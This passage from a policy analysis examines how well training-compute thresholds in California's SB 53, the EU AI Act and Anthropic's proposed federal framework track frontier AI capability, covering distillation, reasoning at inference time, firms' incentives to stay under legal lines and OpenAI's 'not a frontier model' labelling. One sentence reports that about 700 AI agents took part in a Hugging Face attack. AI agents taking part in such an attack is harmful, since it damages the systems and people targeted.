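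Better algorithms alone do not explain why the best models would fall below the threshold, because a company that discovers an improvement can use it to build a stronger model with the same compute instead of an equally strong model with less. If every leading developer did this, the most capable models would stay above 10^26. Weaker developers could match older frontier models while staying below the threshold, but regulators would still see the newest dangers first in the largest models.

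McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this pattern no longer holds reliably. A leading company advanced the frontier several times in one year without using 10^26 FLOP each time. Its reasons may have been commercial. A smaller model costs less to run for every user, so a developer that expects heavy demand has an incentive to improve training rather than build a larger model.

### Distillation

Distillation separates size from ability more abruptly, because a small model can learn in one short training run what took a large model far longer. DeepSeek tested this in its January 2025 technical report on R1, using the model to produce about 800,000 worked examples and then fine-tuning several smaller models on them, including a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

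They compared this model with another of the same size that had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning instead, without R1's examples. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American high school students, the results were:

| Model | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 percent |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's examples | 72.6 percent |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0 percent |

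The distillation took very little compute. If each example was 10,000 tokens long, a single pass through all of them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter student model on 18 trillion tokens would have taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the distillation would have raised the compute total a regulator tracks by less than 0.05%.

The experiment is limited evidence about dangerous models because its examples were mostly about reasoning, and a student that does well in mathematics may still lack its teacher's broader knowledge. Distillation also requires a trained teacher, so it better explains how capable models spread than how they first appear. However, a frontier-advancing model could fall below the threshold if its developer distilled it from a stronger teacher kept private, since SB 53 does not clearly count the teacher's compute.

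### Computation after training

A model's ability also depends on how much computation it uses to answer. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before answering, and writing more steps generally helps on hard problems. A user can also ask the same question many times and take the most common answer.

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, solved 71.0 percent of the same competition problems when it gave one answer to each. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, the score rose to 86.7 percent. The model's parameters and training compute were the same in both cases.

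The extra computation is tiny compared with training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and R1-Zero has 37 billion active parameters. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, 64 of them take:

64 × 10,000 × 2 × (37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.7 × 10^16 FLOP

Training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. A user would have to ask about 70 million questions in this way to use as much compute. Anyone with access to the model can therefore make it noticeably more capable, at least on problems with a single checkable answer, with a very small fraction of the compute used to train it.

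Majority voting works less well for tasks such as designing software, where two good answers may look very different. For these tasks, a developer can run many copies of a model as agents that divide the work. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. A model's training compute is the same whether it runs as one agent or 700, even though the risk differs.

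Compute thresholds generally don't count the computation a model uses to reason when it answers a prompt. SB 53 does count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, so this training can push a model over the law's threshold.

Without compute totals for individual Claude models, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much each of these causes contributed. The causes also reinforce one another. Better algorithms produce a stronger teacher, the teacher produces better examples, and the student needs so little compute that it can run for a long time on each question.

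### Hooker's critique after two years

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in July 2024. Her paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss models that pose serious risks.

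Hooker cited small models that outperformed much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, did better than Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters released a year earlier, in 2023. She also pointed to techniques that improve a model after pre-training or while it is running, most of which add little to its training compute. In her view, scaling laws did not make compute a good guide to what a model can do, because they predict its average error much better than whether it will have a particular ability. No model then in use had reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so she saw it as a guess about future dangers that did not address present ones.

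The comparison with Falcon is slightly weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 7.2 × 10^23, so Falcon used about five times as much compute. Much of the apparent gap came from comparing parameters, which most laws had already rejected as a measure.

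Hooker's doubts about the durability of the thresholds have proved largely right. She expected developers to find ways to improve models without ever-larger training runs, and within two and a half years a leading company had released models that advanced the frontier but fell below the American threshold. The techniques she emphasized, such as letting a model reason at length, have since become standard.

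Her broader doubts about compute as a measure have held up less well. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, though their data ended in March 2025 and excluded reasoning models. If better methods reach all developers at about the same time, the models with the most compute will still tend to be the best, even as the amount needed for any given ability falls. The 2026 evidence is stronger against the 10^26 threshold than against using compute to compare models released in the same year.

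Defenders such as Heim and Koessler can reply that they proposed compute only as an easy first filter before testing, and that such a filter does not need to be exact.

This reply is only partly convincing, because testing corrects only one of the two kinds of mistake a filter can make. Suppose there are 100 new models, ten of which could help someone carry out a serious attack. A compute threshold selects 25 models for testing, including eight of the dangerous ones. The tests clear the 17 harmless models, whose developers have lost some time and money. But nobody has to test the two dangerous models that the threshold missed, so better tests would not find them.

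A first filter therefore has to err on the side of including models. In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 could be defended by assuming that any model with alarming new abilities would probably exceed it. McCandlish's disclosure undermines this assumption, though it does not show that any of the Claude models was dangerous. The first filter is supposed to send models that advance the frontier on for testing.

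The European filter is less likely to miss capable models, because its threshold is a tenth of California's and the Commission can designate models that fall below it. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in 2025 that more efficient training might put riskier models below California's threshold. California officials cannot extend the law to such a model until the legislature changes the definitions, even if everyone agrees that the law should cover it.

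### Large models that pose little of the risk

The opposite mistake is to regulate a model that took a great deal of compute to train but poses little of the danger the law is meant to address. This often happens as models age. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This is almost four times the European threshold, so the AI Act presumes that the model has systemic risk.

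At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, matching Llama 3.1 405B in December 2026 would take only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A new model with the same abilities would be below the European threshold, and its provider would have only the basic duties. Two equally capable models could have different legal status because one company trained its model 29 months earlier and less efficiently. Either the older model would be wrongly classified as a systemic risk or the newer one would be wrongly left out, depending on whether models with these abilities still pose that risk.

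Regular updates can also push a harmless model over a threshold. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10^23 FLOP each month to update its knowledge, the cumulative total after a year is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a 10^25 threshold. The model knows more recent news, but it may be no better at writing malware than it was before the updates.

A developer might also train a very large general-purpose model on data filtered to remove most of what would help someone make a biological weapon. If the filtering works, the model poses less of that risk than a smaller model trained on unfiltered data. SB 53 would still treat the larger model as a frontier model. This is easier to justify than the other two cases, because the developer could be wrong about how well the filtering worked and the state would want to see the test results.

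How much over-inclusion matters depends on the duties it brings and how easily a developer can have the classification removed. In Europe, the provider of the updated model could contest its classification, but the duties would apply until the Commission agreed. SB 53 has no such procedure, but an old, unaltered model creates little paperwork.

LawAI expects regulators to eventually become confident that models above a threshold no longer deserve special attention, and to want to remove their duties. It also warns that a threshold can cover older models unnecessarily while missing capable new ones. Raising the threshold would release older models such as Llama 3.1 405B from duties they may no longer need, but it would also exclude more of the efficient new models. Lowering it would cover more of the new models, but also more of the older ones.

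## Incentives to stay under a line or avoid a label

A model may fall below a compute threshold because its developer found a more efficient way to train it, or because the developer wanted to avoid the duties that begin there. Banks and French employers have responded to similar incentives, but there is no public proof that an AI developer has limited a model's training because of a legal threshold. The best-documented cases in AI concern the word "frontier", which OpenAI said in 2025 did not apply to two of its new models.

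### When it pays to stop short

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and crossing the American threshold of 10^26 would cost it $5 million in testing, staff and legal advice. It will compare that $5 million with the profit it would lose by stopping at the threshold.

A simple model gives a rough idea of the loss. Assume that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to what the model earns, and that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated. Without any regulation, the company would add compute until the next operation cost as much as it earned. If that planned amount is r times the threshold, stopping at the threshold loses:

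$70 million × (r ln r − r + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The results for five companies are:

| Planned compute | Profit lost by stopping at 10^26 | Cheaper choice if compliance costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $0.3 million | Stop at the threshold |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $1.3 million | Stop at the threshold |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $7.6 million | Cross it |
| 2 × 10^26 | $27 million | Cross it |
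| 3 × 10^26 | $91 million | Cross it |

A company loses little profit by making a small cut to its planned training compute, because the last operations in the plan earn barely more than they cost. If the plan calls for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, cutting to the threshold of 10^26 and keeping the plan are equally profitable. If every company reasoned this way, models would cluster at the threshold, none would fall between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26, and larger models would not change.

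A given compliance cost matters more at a lower threshold, where training is cheaper. At the same prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, so a $5 million compliance cost would make it worth stopping there for any company planning a run up to 2.4 times that size. A run at the European threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models costs only about $70,000, so a $100,000 compliance cost would deter companies planning runs up to about three times the threshold from crossing it. The incentive to stay under the line may therefore be strongest for small developers, although the open-source exemption weakens it. These compliance costs are invented, and the calculation leaves out salaries and research.

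SB 53 gives companies less reason to stay below its compute threshold than the example suggests. Developers with modest revenue have few duties to avoid. A company that has already trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer, so keeping its next model below the threshold avoids only the work tied to that model.

Most of the cost of complying with SB 53 begins when a frontier developer's annual revenue passes $500 million. Few companies would limit their growth to stay below that line, although *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, warned that it could distort growth. A company with $490 million in revenue and 50 percent annual growth would have to turn away about $235 million in sales the next year to avoid writing a safety framework.

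*Beyond FLOPs*, an article by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies that has been in force since January 2025. The rule prohibits certain investments involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and requires investors to report certain others above 10^23. A Chinese start-up that relies on American investors could therefore lose far more by crossing 10^25 than a Californian company would by crossing 10^26.

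### What happened at other thresholds

French employers take on many extra duties at 50 employees, such as setting up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a bulge of firms with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, using tax records that covered about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year. It estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor, and that the number of firms at each size did not return to a normal pattern until about 59 employees.

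Their data came from employers' own reports. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the same measure from payroll records, which employers cannot easily manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold, so many firms had apparently passed 50 employees and kept reporting 49.

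Garicano and colleagues had also obtained similar cost estimates from payroll data, because the estimates depend mainly on a shortage of firms at all sizes above 50 employees. The overall cost of the rules is therefore still in dispute. The payroll evidence is more convincing on the spike itself, since Askenazy and colleagues exactly matched the definition used in the tax returns.

American banks provide a second test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought extra supervision for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including annual stress tests and a cap on debit card fees. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, looked at quarterly asset figures for banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion. The share of these figures below $10 billion rose from 48 percent before the act to 77 percent afterward. Banks just under the line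 also became about half as likely to cross it and stay above it for a year.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) estimated the cost of the rules from how banks clustered below the size thresholds. The rules that begin at $10 billion in assets cost banks an estimated 0.41 percent of their profits, and the further rules at $50 billion cost another 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total was about $4.2 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. A fairly small cost was therefore enough to change what banks did.

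Clustering also declined when the rules became lighter. Alvero and colleagues found less of it after Congress relaxed the act in 2018. Siedlarek and Wang, in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, found less clustering below $50 billion after regulators removed that line in 2019 and spread the duties over several higher ones. This weakens the argument that banks just liked to stop at round numbers.

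A bank can hold its assets at $9.9 billion for years, but AI developers' plans tend to grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of frontier systems. At that rate, a company's plans would grow from 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations in about three months, so a $5 million compliance cost would delay its crossing the line by about that long. Competition may shorten the delay, because customers can switch to a slightly better model much more easily than they can change banks.

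The French costs also grow with each employee, while a safety framework or an incident-reporting system probably costs about the same whatever the model's exact size. A fixed cost should affect only plans close to the threshold. The payroll records offer the most relevant lesson for AI, since AI developers also report their own figures.

### Training less and counting less

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that developers might train models only up to a threshold, leaving them more biased and error-prone than if training had continued. Lenhart and colleagues warn that the European systemic-risk threshold may encourage developers to focus on getting below it instead of making their models safer. Neither group gives an example of a company that has done so. Cutting safety training would save little compute, because fine-tuning usually takes a very small share of the total.

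A law that leads a company to train a smaller model may still serve its purpose. Liberty Street Economics notes that rules that tighten with size may usefully discourage banks from becoming too big to fail. Similarly, if risk rises with compute, a law that leads to smaller models reduces some risk. The law's purpose is defeated when a developer gets the same abilities in a way the law does not count, such as by distilling another company's model.

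Developers also have ordinary reasons to use less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 operations. This could reflect better methods, a wish to make models cheaper to run, or an effort to avoid regulation. Avoidance seems the least likely, because Anthropic publishes safety reports with its major releases anyway and would save little.

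Changing the count is easier than changing the model. In France, the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the reported workforce passed 49. In practice, the reported number mattered more than the real one, partly because unions and employees could look it up, while the legal number was hard to calculate.

An AI developer close to a threshold may be able to stay under it without reporting a false figure. The rules leave some questions open, such as how to treat failed runs or, in California, synthetic data, and a company can choose whichever reasonable answer gives the lower total. Two companies could answer these questions differently in good faith and put identical models in different categories. There appears to be no public case of a regulator rejecting a developer's total, but this is weak evidence that the totals are right, because California does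 not collect them and the European Commission hears mainly from companies that say they are above the threshold.

### OpenAI's "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, with a system card, a report on how it had tested the model. In the original version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest language model. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.5 introduced no new frontier capabilities and did worse than the company's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous abilities.

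According to *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025), OpenAI deleted the line within hours, for unclear reasons. The label did not lead to thin documentation in this case. The card covered tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and resistance to jailbreaks, and work by two outside groups, Apollo Research and METR. OpenAI rated the model a medium risk overall.

No law on frontier models could have directly caused the statement. President Trump had revoked the federal reporting order the month before, California had not yet passed SB 53, and the European duties would not begin for another five months. Kahn's account suggests a commercial explanation. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5, but its abilities had not improved enough. CEO Sam Altman warned on the day of release that it "won't crush benchmarks". Calling the model less than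 frontier lowered expectations for an expensive product that trailed a rival's on some tests.

The statement would not have determined GPT-4.5's category under SB 53, which depends on compute. OpenAI has not published the model's total compute. But the estimates that Singer and Phillips-Robins cited later that year placed recent OpenAI models among the few above 10^26 operations, and GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model in February. It may well have been a frontier model under SB 53, even though it was not one by OpenAI's definition.

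Two months later, the label affected whether OpenAI published a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. In the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.1 matched or improved on GPT-4.5 in many key capabilities at much lower cost. For that reason, it planned to withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers that July.

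So OpenAI documented GPT-4.5 in detail and then replaced it, for those customers, with a model of similar ability that had no system card. OpenAI's stated reason for publishing less was the new model's category. OpenAI had defined that category itself, and no American or European law then required a system card for either model. A documentation rule that compares each release with the best existing model would let a company leave out its second-best models, even if they had the most users.

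Companies also have a strong reason to call their models "frontier." Leading developers fund the Frontier Model Forum, and customers and investors want to know who is ahead. Kahn treated the launch of GPT-4.5 as a sign that OpenAI had lost its clear lead. A company that says its new model is not frontier invites similar coverage, so it is most likely to say so when the model is plainly behind or when it already sells a better one.

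There seems to have been no public dispute over whether a particular model is a frontier model under SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken the law with its latest releases because it had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The group assumed that the law covers OpenAI and disputed whether the company had met its duties. Outsiders would find it hard to dispute a model's category, since developers do not have to publish the compute figure that decides it.

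### Where a company releases a model, and who trains it

A company can also avoid a category by not releasing a model where the category applies. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The license for Llama 3.2, released that September, allowed developers based in the EU to use the text-only models but not the multimodal ones.

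The AI Act's thresholds do not explain Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe in July 2024, although the Act had just become law. The news site Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law and its effect on training with European users' data. That same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, a text model well above the Act's systemic-risk threshold. Meta would have had reason to withhold that model too if it had been avoiding the systemic-risk category.

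A large company can stay out of SB 53 by using a model that someone else trained. *More on SB 53* notes that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them that trained a frontier model would immediately have the full duties of a large frontier developer. On the article's reading of the law, a company that licensed and customized a frontier model would have none of those duties, though Curl's question about fine-tuning, described earlier, makes this less certain.

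The article concedes that nearly all of these companies would license a model even without the law, because training one is expensive and difficult. The category therefore probably causes their choice only in rare cases.

A large company might avoid the duties SB 53 adds for large developers by buying a model from an independent developer. Moving the work to a subsidiary would not have this effect, because the law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. *More on SB 53* warns that revenue thresholds can favor large buyers who leave the regulated activity to smaller, exempt companies. For example, a retailer with $50 billion in revenue could pay a start-up to train a frontier model. The start-up would have only the basic duties as long as its own revenue stayed below $500 million and the retailer did not control it. This arrangement is legal and may have good commercial reasons,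 so even a documented case would not prove that the buyer was trying to avoid regulation.

### Asking for a different definition

Companies can also lobby to change the category. California's legislators responded to objections by raising the revenue line in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have left the upper tier without changing anything it did. New York's amendments had a similar effect for companies that spend heavily on training but earn little. These changes are on the public record, unlike a decision about how long to train a model.

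Claims about cost are a large part of such lobbying, and evidence from banks gives some reason to doubt them. Alvero and colleagues found that banks usually estimated their compliance costs to be much higher than their behavior implied, and think the banks may have inflated the figures to win regulatory relief. Legislators cannot check AI companies' estimates this way because they cannot yet see how the companies behave near the thresholds.

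Not all lobbying aims for a narrower law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" and acknowledged that the law might not cover some powerful models, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack, although the company had opposed the law before it passed, as Constantin notes.

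OpenAI's proposal to cover models during training and testing would add duties for frontier developers without changing the compute threshold. An established company can benefit from stricter duties if its rivals find them harder to meet. In California, the revenue test limits this advantage because duties placed only on large frontier developers would not apply to the smallest rivals.

### How to test for avoidance

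Going by the bank studies, good evidence of avoidance would be a cluster of training totals just below a threshold, with a gap just above it. The cluster would appear only after lawmakers announced the threshold, and not at other round numbers. If a legislature later moved the threshold, the cluster should move too. Alvero and colleagues found no clustering among banks at the regulatory lines before the Dodd-Frank Act, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion.

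Nobody can run this test properly at 10^26 operations because only a handful of models had passed that figure by mid-2026, and a few models can fall on one side of a line by chance. Liberty Street Economics likewise found too few banks at the $50 billion and $250 billion lines to draw a conclusion. Alvero and colleagues later detected clustering at $50 billion using more years of data.

The totals are also private, and outsiders' estimates may be off by more than the gap they are looking for. In a simulation by Garicano and colleagues, the bulge of firms below 50 employees is almost impossible to see once the typical error reaches about 65 percent upward or 40 percent downward. An outside estimate of a secret training run can easily be that far off.

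Even if developers published their totals, clustering below the threshold would not show whether they had trained less or left some of their computation out of the total. Researchers in France could separate real restraint from favorable reporting only because they had payroll records as well as tax returns. For AI, the equivalent would be cloud providers' billing records. Developers would probably be training less if the billed chip-hours clustered below the threshold along with the declared totals, and leaving computation out if only the declared totals did. It might be easier to prove that a single company had stopped a training run because of the law, using internal documents or an employee's testimony.

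The test is more practical at the European threshold of 10^23. Hundreds of models are near or above it, and many open developers publish both parameters and training tokens, so anyone can estimate the compute. The European Commission's move from a draft threshold of 10^22 to a final one of 10^23 would also help, because a cluster caused by the final rule should appear just below 10^23, among models planned after July 2025, rather than just below 10^22.

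## Revising the thresholds or replacing them

A compute threshold fixed in law covers more models every year because developers keep training larger ones. But better methods let some very capable models stay below it. Lawmakers can change the threshold or measure something else. In late 2026, Anthropic's proposal for a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP started an argument about whether a lower threshold would burden start-ups.

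### How many models will cross the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have released between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The table gives the median forecast of the cumulative total for each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
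|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning began by assuming that the total computation used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. They got that rate by averaging two estimates, giving the lower one three times as much weight. Training compute grew 6.3 times a year between 2017 and 2023, while a forecast based on the supply and use of AI chips gave 3.4 times a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of the total computation would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that.

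Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90 percent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about 9 percent to models in the next range down. This pattern had been fairly steady since 2017, so they assumed it would continue. A program drew random models from each size range until the models had used up that range's share of the compute, and repeated this 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

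One influential assumption is the share of a year's training compute that the largest single run uses. If it uses half, at most one other company can train a model of that size. If it uses 5 percent, there is room for 20 such models. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between these two values.

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The result for 2024, which they had left out of the fitting, is more convincing. The method gave 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had counted 24, although they had set the size of the year's largest model in advance. By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, which also fits the forecast.

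The forecast for 10^26 may now be a little high. Its range for the end of 2026 starts at 12 models, but the law firm Crowell & Moring put the number in mid-2026 at a handful. Developers could have released several more since then, and outsiders may have missed some. But McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 also suggests slower growth than forecast. If companies shift computing power from training to experiments and to answering users faster than Kumar and Manning assumed, fewer models will exceed 10^26.

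The forecast, like Epoch AI's count of models above 10^23, is only a rough guide to how many models a law covers. It relies on a database of notable models, which misses some obscure ones, and it leaves out companies that modify other people's models.

Even the low end of the forecast would mean far more work for regulators. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or narrow the category.

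### Who can change the numbers

The procedures for changing a threshold differ a good deal:

| Threshold | Who can change it without a new law | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 | European Commission, by rewriting its guidelines | The number and the other conditions, within the Act's definition |
| EU, 10^25 | European Commission, by delegated act | The number, and it can add benchmarks and indicators |
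| California, SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing |
| California, earlier draft of SB 53 | Attorney general, by regulation | Which developers the law covers |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | The amount of compute, but not the $100 million cost test |

A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power in the AI Act. It does not require a new law, but the European Parliament or the Council can block it. Article 51(3) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the threshold, and these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let a smaller training run produce the same abilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford a large run, which is a reason to raise it if the Commission wants to keep the category small.

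In California, section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, which is part of SB 53, requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department's yearly recommendations are not binding, and the first are due by January 1, 2027.

Under the statute, the definitions of frontier models and frontier developers are meant to cover those "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the definition of large frontier developers is meant to cover those that are "well-resourced". The current definitions already fall short, because they leave out some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026, and the definition of large frontier developers leaves out well-funded start-ups with little revenue.

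The department also has to consider whether a definition is simple, whether a company can tell in advance that it applies, and whether outsiders can verify this. No measure does well on all three. A company knows its training compute in advance, but outsiders can't check it. Outsiders can check a model's abilities, which the company doesn't know in advance.

The California Department of Technology said it would review public comments only if it received them before June 1, 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and McCandlish's disclosure came in December, so those comments could not address either. The department can still consider both, because the statute directs it to assess recent evidence.

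California has twice considered letting an official make binding changes. SB 1047 would have kept the 10^26 threshold in force if the agency did nothing, so a delay would not have left a gap in the law. In SB 53, legislators kept the decision for themselves, which is understandable because changing the definition changes which companies face penalties. But they have to act quickly for the definition to keep up. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute behind frontier models. At four times a year, a threshold would have to rise tenfold about every 20 months to stay at the same fraction of the largest run.

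Changing a threshold's number may not be enough, and Bommasani and colleagues advised California to make sure it could also revise or replace the metric. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

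### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government, in June. It would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. But a developer would also have to meet at least one of two conditions on its size:

- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation.
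- It spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and let an independent evaluator examine them. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also says the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case it may make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities.

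Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had earlier suggested a similar mix, listing computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending as possible criteria. It gave example cutoffs of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research and development or capital spending. The revenue figure has since risen fivefold, to about $500 million, as it did in SB 53.

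Anthropic also wrote a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published a leaked copy on October 16, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote in a post on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

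Sacks made another argument on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, so the rules would also reach companies with much less capable models. Those companies would find the costs harder to bear than their richer rivals would.

The conditions on company size address most of this objection. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $50 million a year and spends $200 million on research and development would have no duties, even though its model is at three times the compute threshold, because the company is far below both size cutoffs. EconoTimes does not mention these conditions in its account of the objection, although The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* had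 reported them when the framework came out.

Sacks objected to the draft bill, which might differ from the framework. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as putting the framework's ideas into legislative language, so the conditions are probably in both.

The word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because a run of 10^25 FLOP already costs only about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and it will get cheaper. As with the state laws, the size conditions will then increasingly determine which companies have duties. A large software company that earns $600 million a year from AI products and trains one mediocre model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to comply, though few people would call it a frontier company. It could also dispute its AI revenue, because the framework does not explain how much of the price of an ordinary product with AI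 features counts. Still, the companies that meet these conditions would be far from most of Silicon Valley.

The comparison with 10^27 may be right for the largest models, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold, and some of them may not have exceeded it at all. A threshold close to 10^27 would exclude all of these models.

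Sacks is right that a fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one, but small companies would be exempt here, while Anthropic and its largest competitors would have to comply. A company just over either cutoff could fairly complain, but it would have at least $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending.

Anthropic's public reply mainly answered other critics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino on whether federal law should override state law, when a court should be able to block a model, and how much harm should count as catastrophic. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language on state law and was open to discussing the other two points. Mowshowitz considered the terms unacceptable even as a compromise, and Hashim argued that the draft was much weaker than the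 FRONTIER Act. Some critics therefore thought the bill would cover too many companies, while others thought it would regulate the covered companies too weakly.

### One efficient model under other tests

Suppose a start-up trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model matches the best models of its year at breaking into computer systems because the start-up used better methods and trained it on a stronger model's answers. The start-up earns $80 million a year, spends $400 million on research and development, and has 3,000 European business customers when it releases the model. The model is below the compute thresholds in California, New York and Illinois and the European threshold for systemic risk.

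Other tests would treat the model as follows:

| Test | What it measures | Who measures it | When | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative compute | Training compute compared with the largest run | The developer, using a figure from the regulator | Before training | No |
| Capability | Performance on tests of dangerous or general abilities | The developer, an outside evaluator or a government body | After training | Yes, if someone runs the tests |
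| Company size | Revenue or research spending | The company's accountants | Once a year | No |
| Users | Number of people or businesses using the model | The company that runs the service | After release | Not at first |
| Anthropic's combination | Compute and company size | The developer | Compute before training, size once a year | No |
| The EU's combination | Compute or capability and impact | The developer, then the Commission | Before or after release | Yes, if the Commission finds it |

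### A compute line that moves

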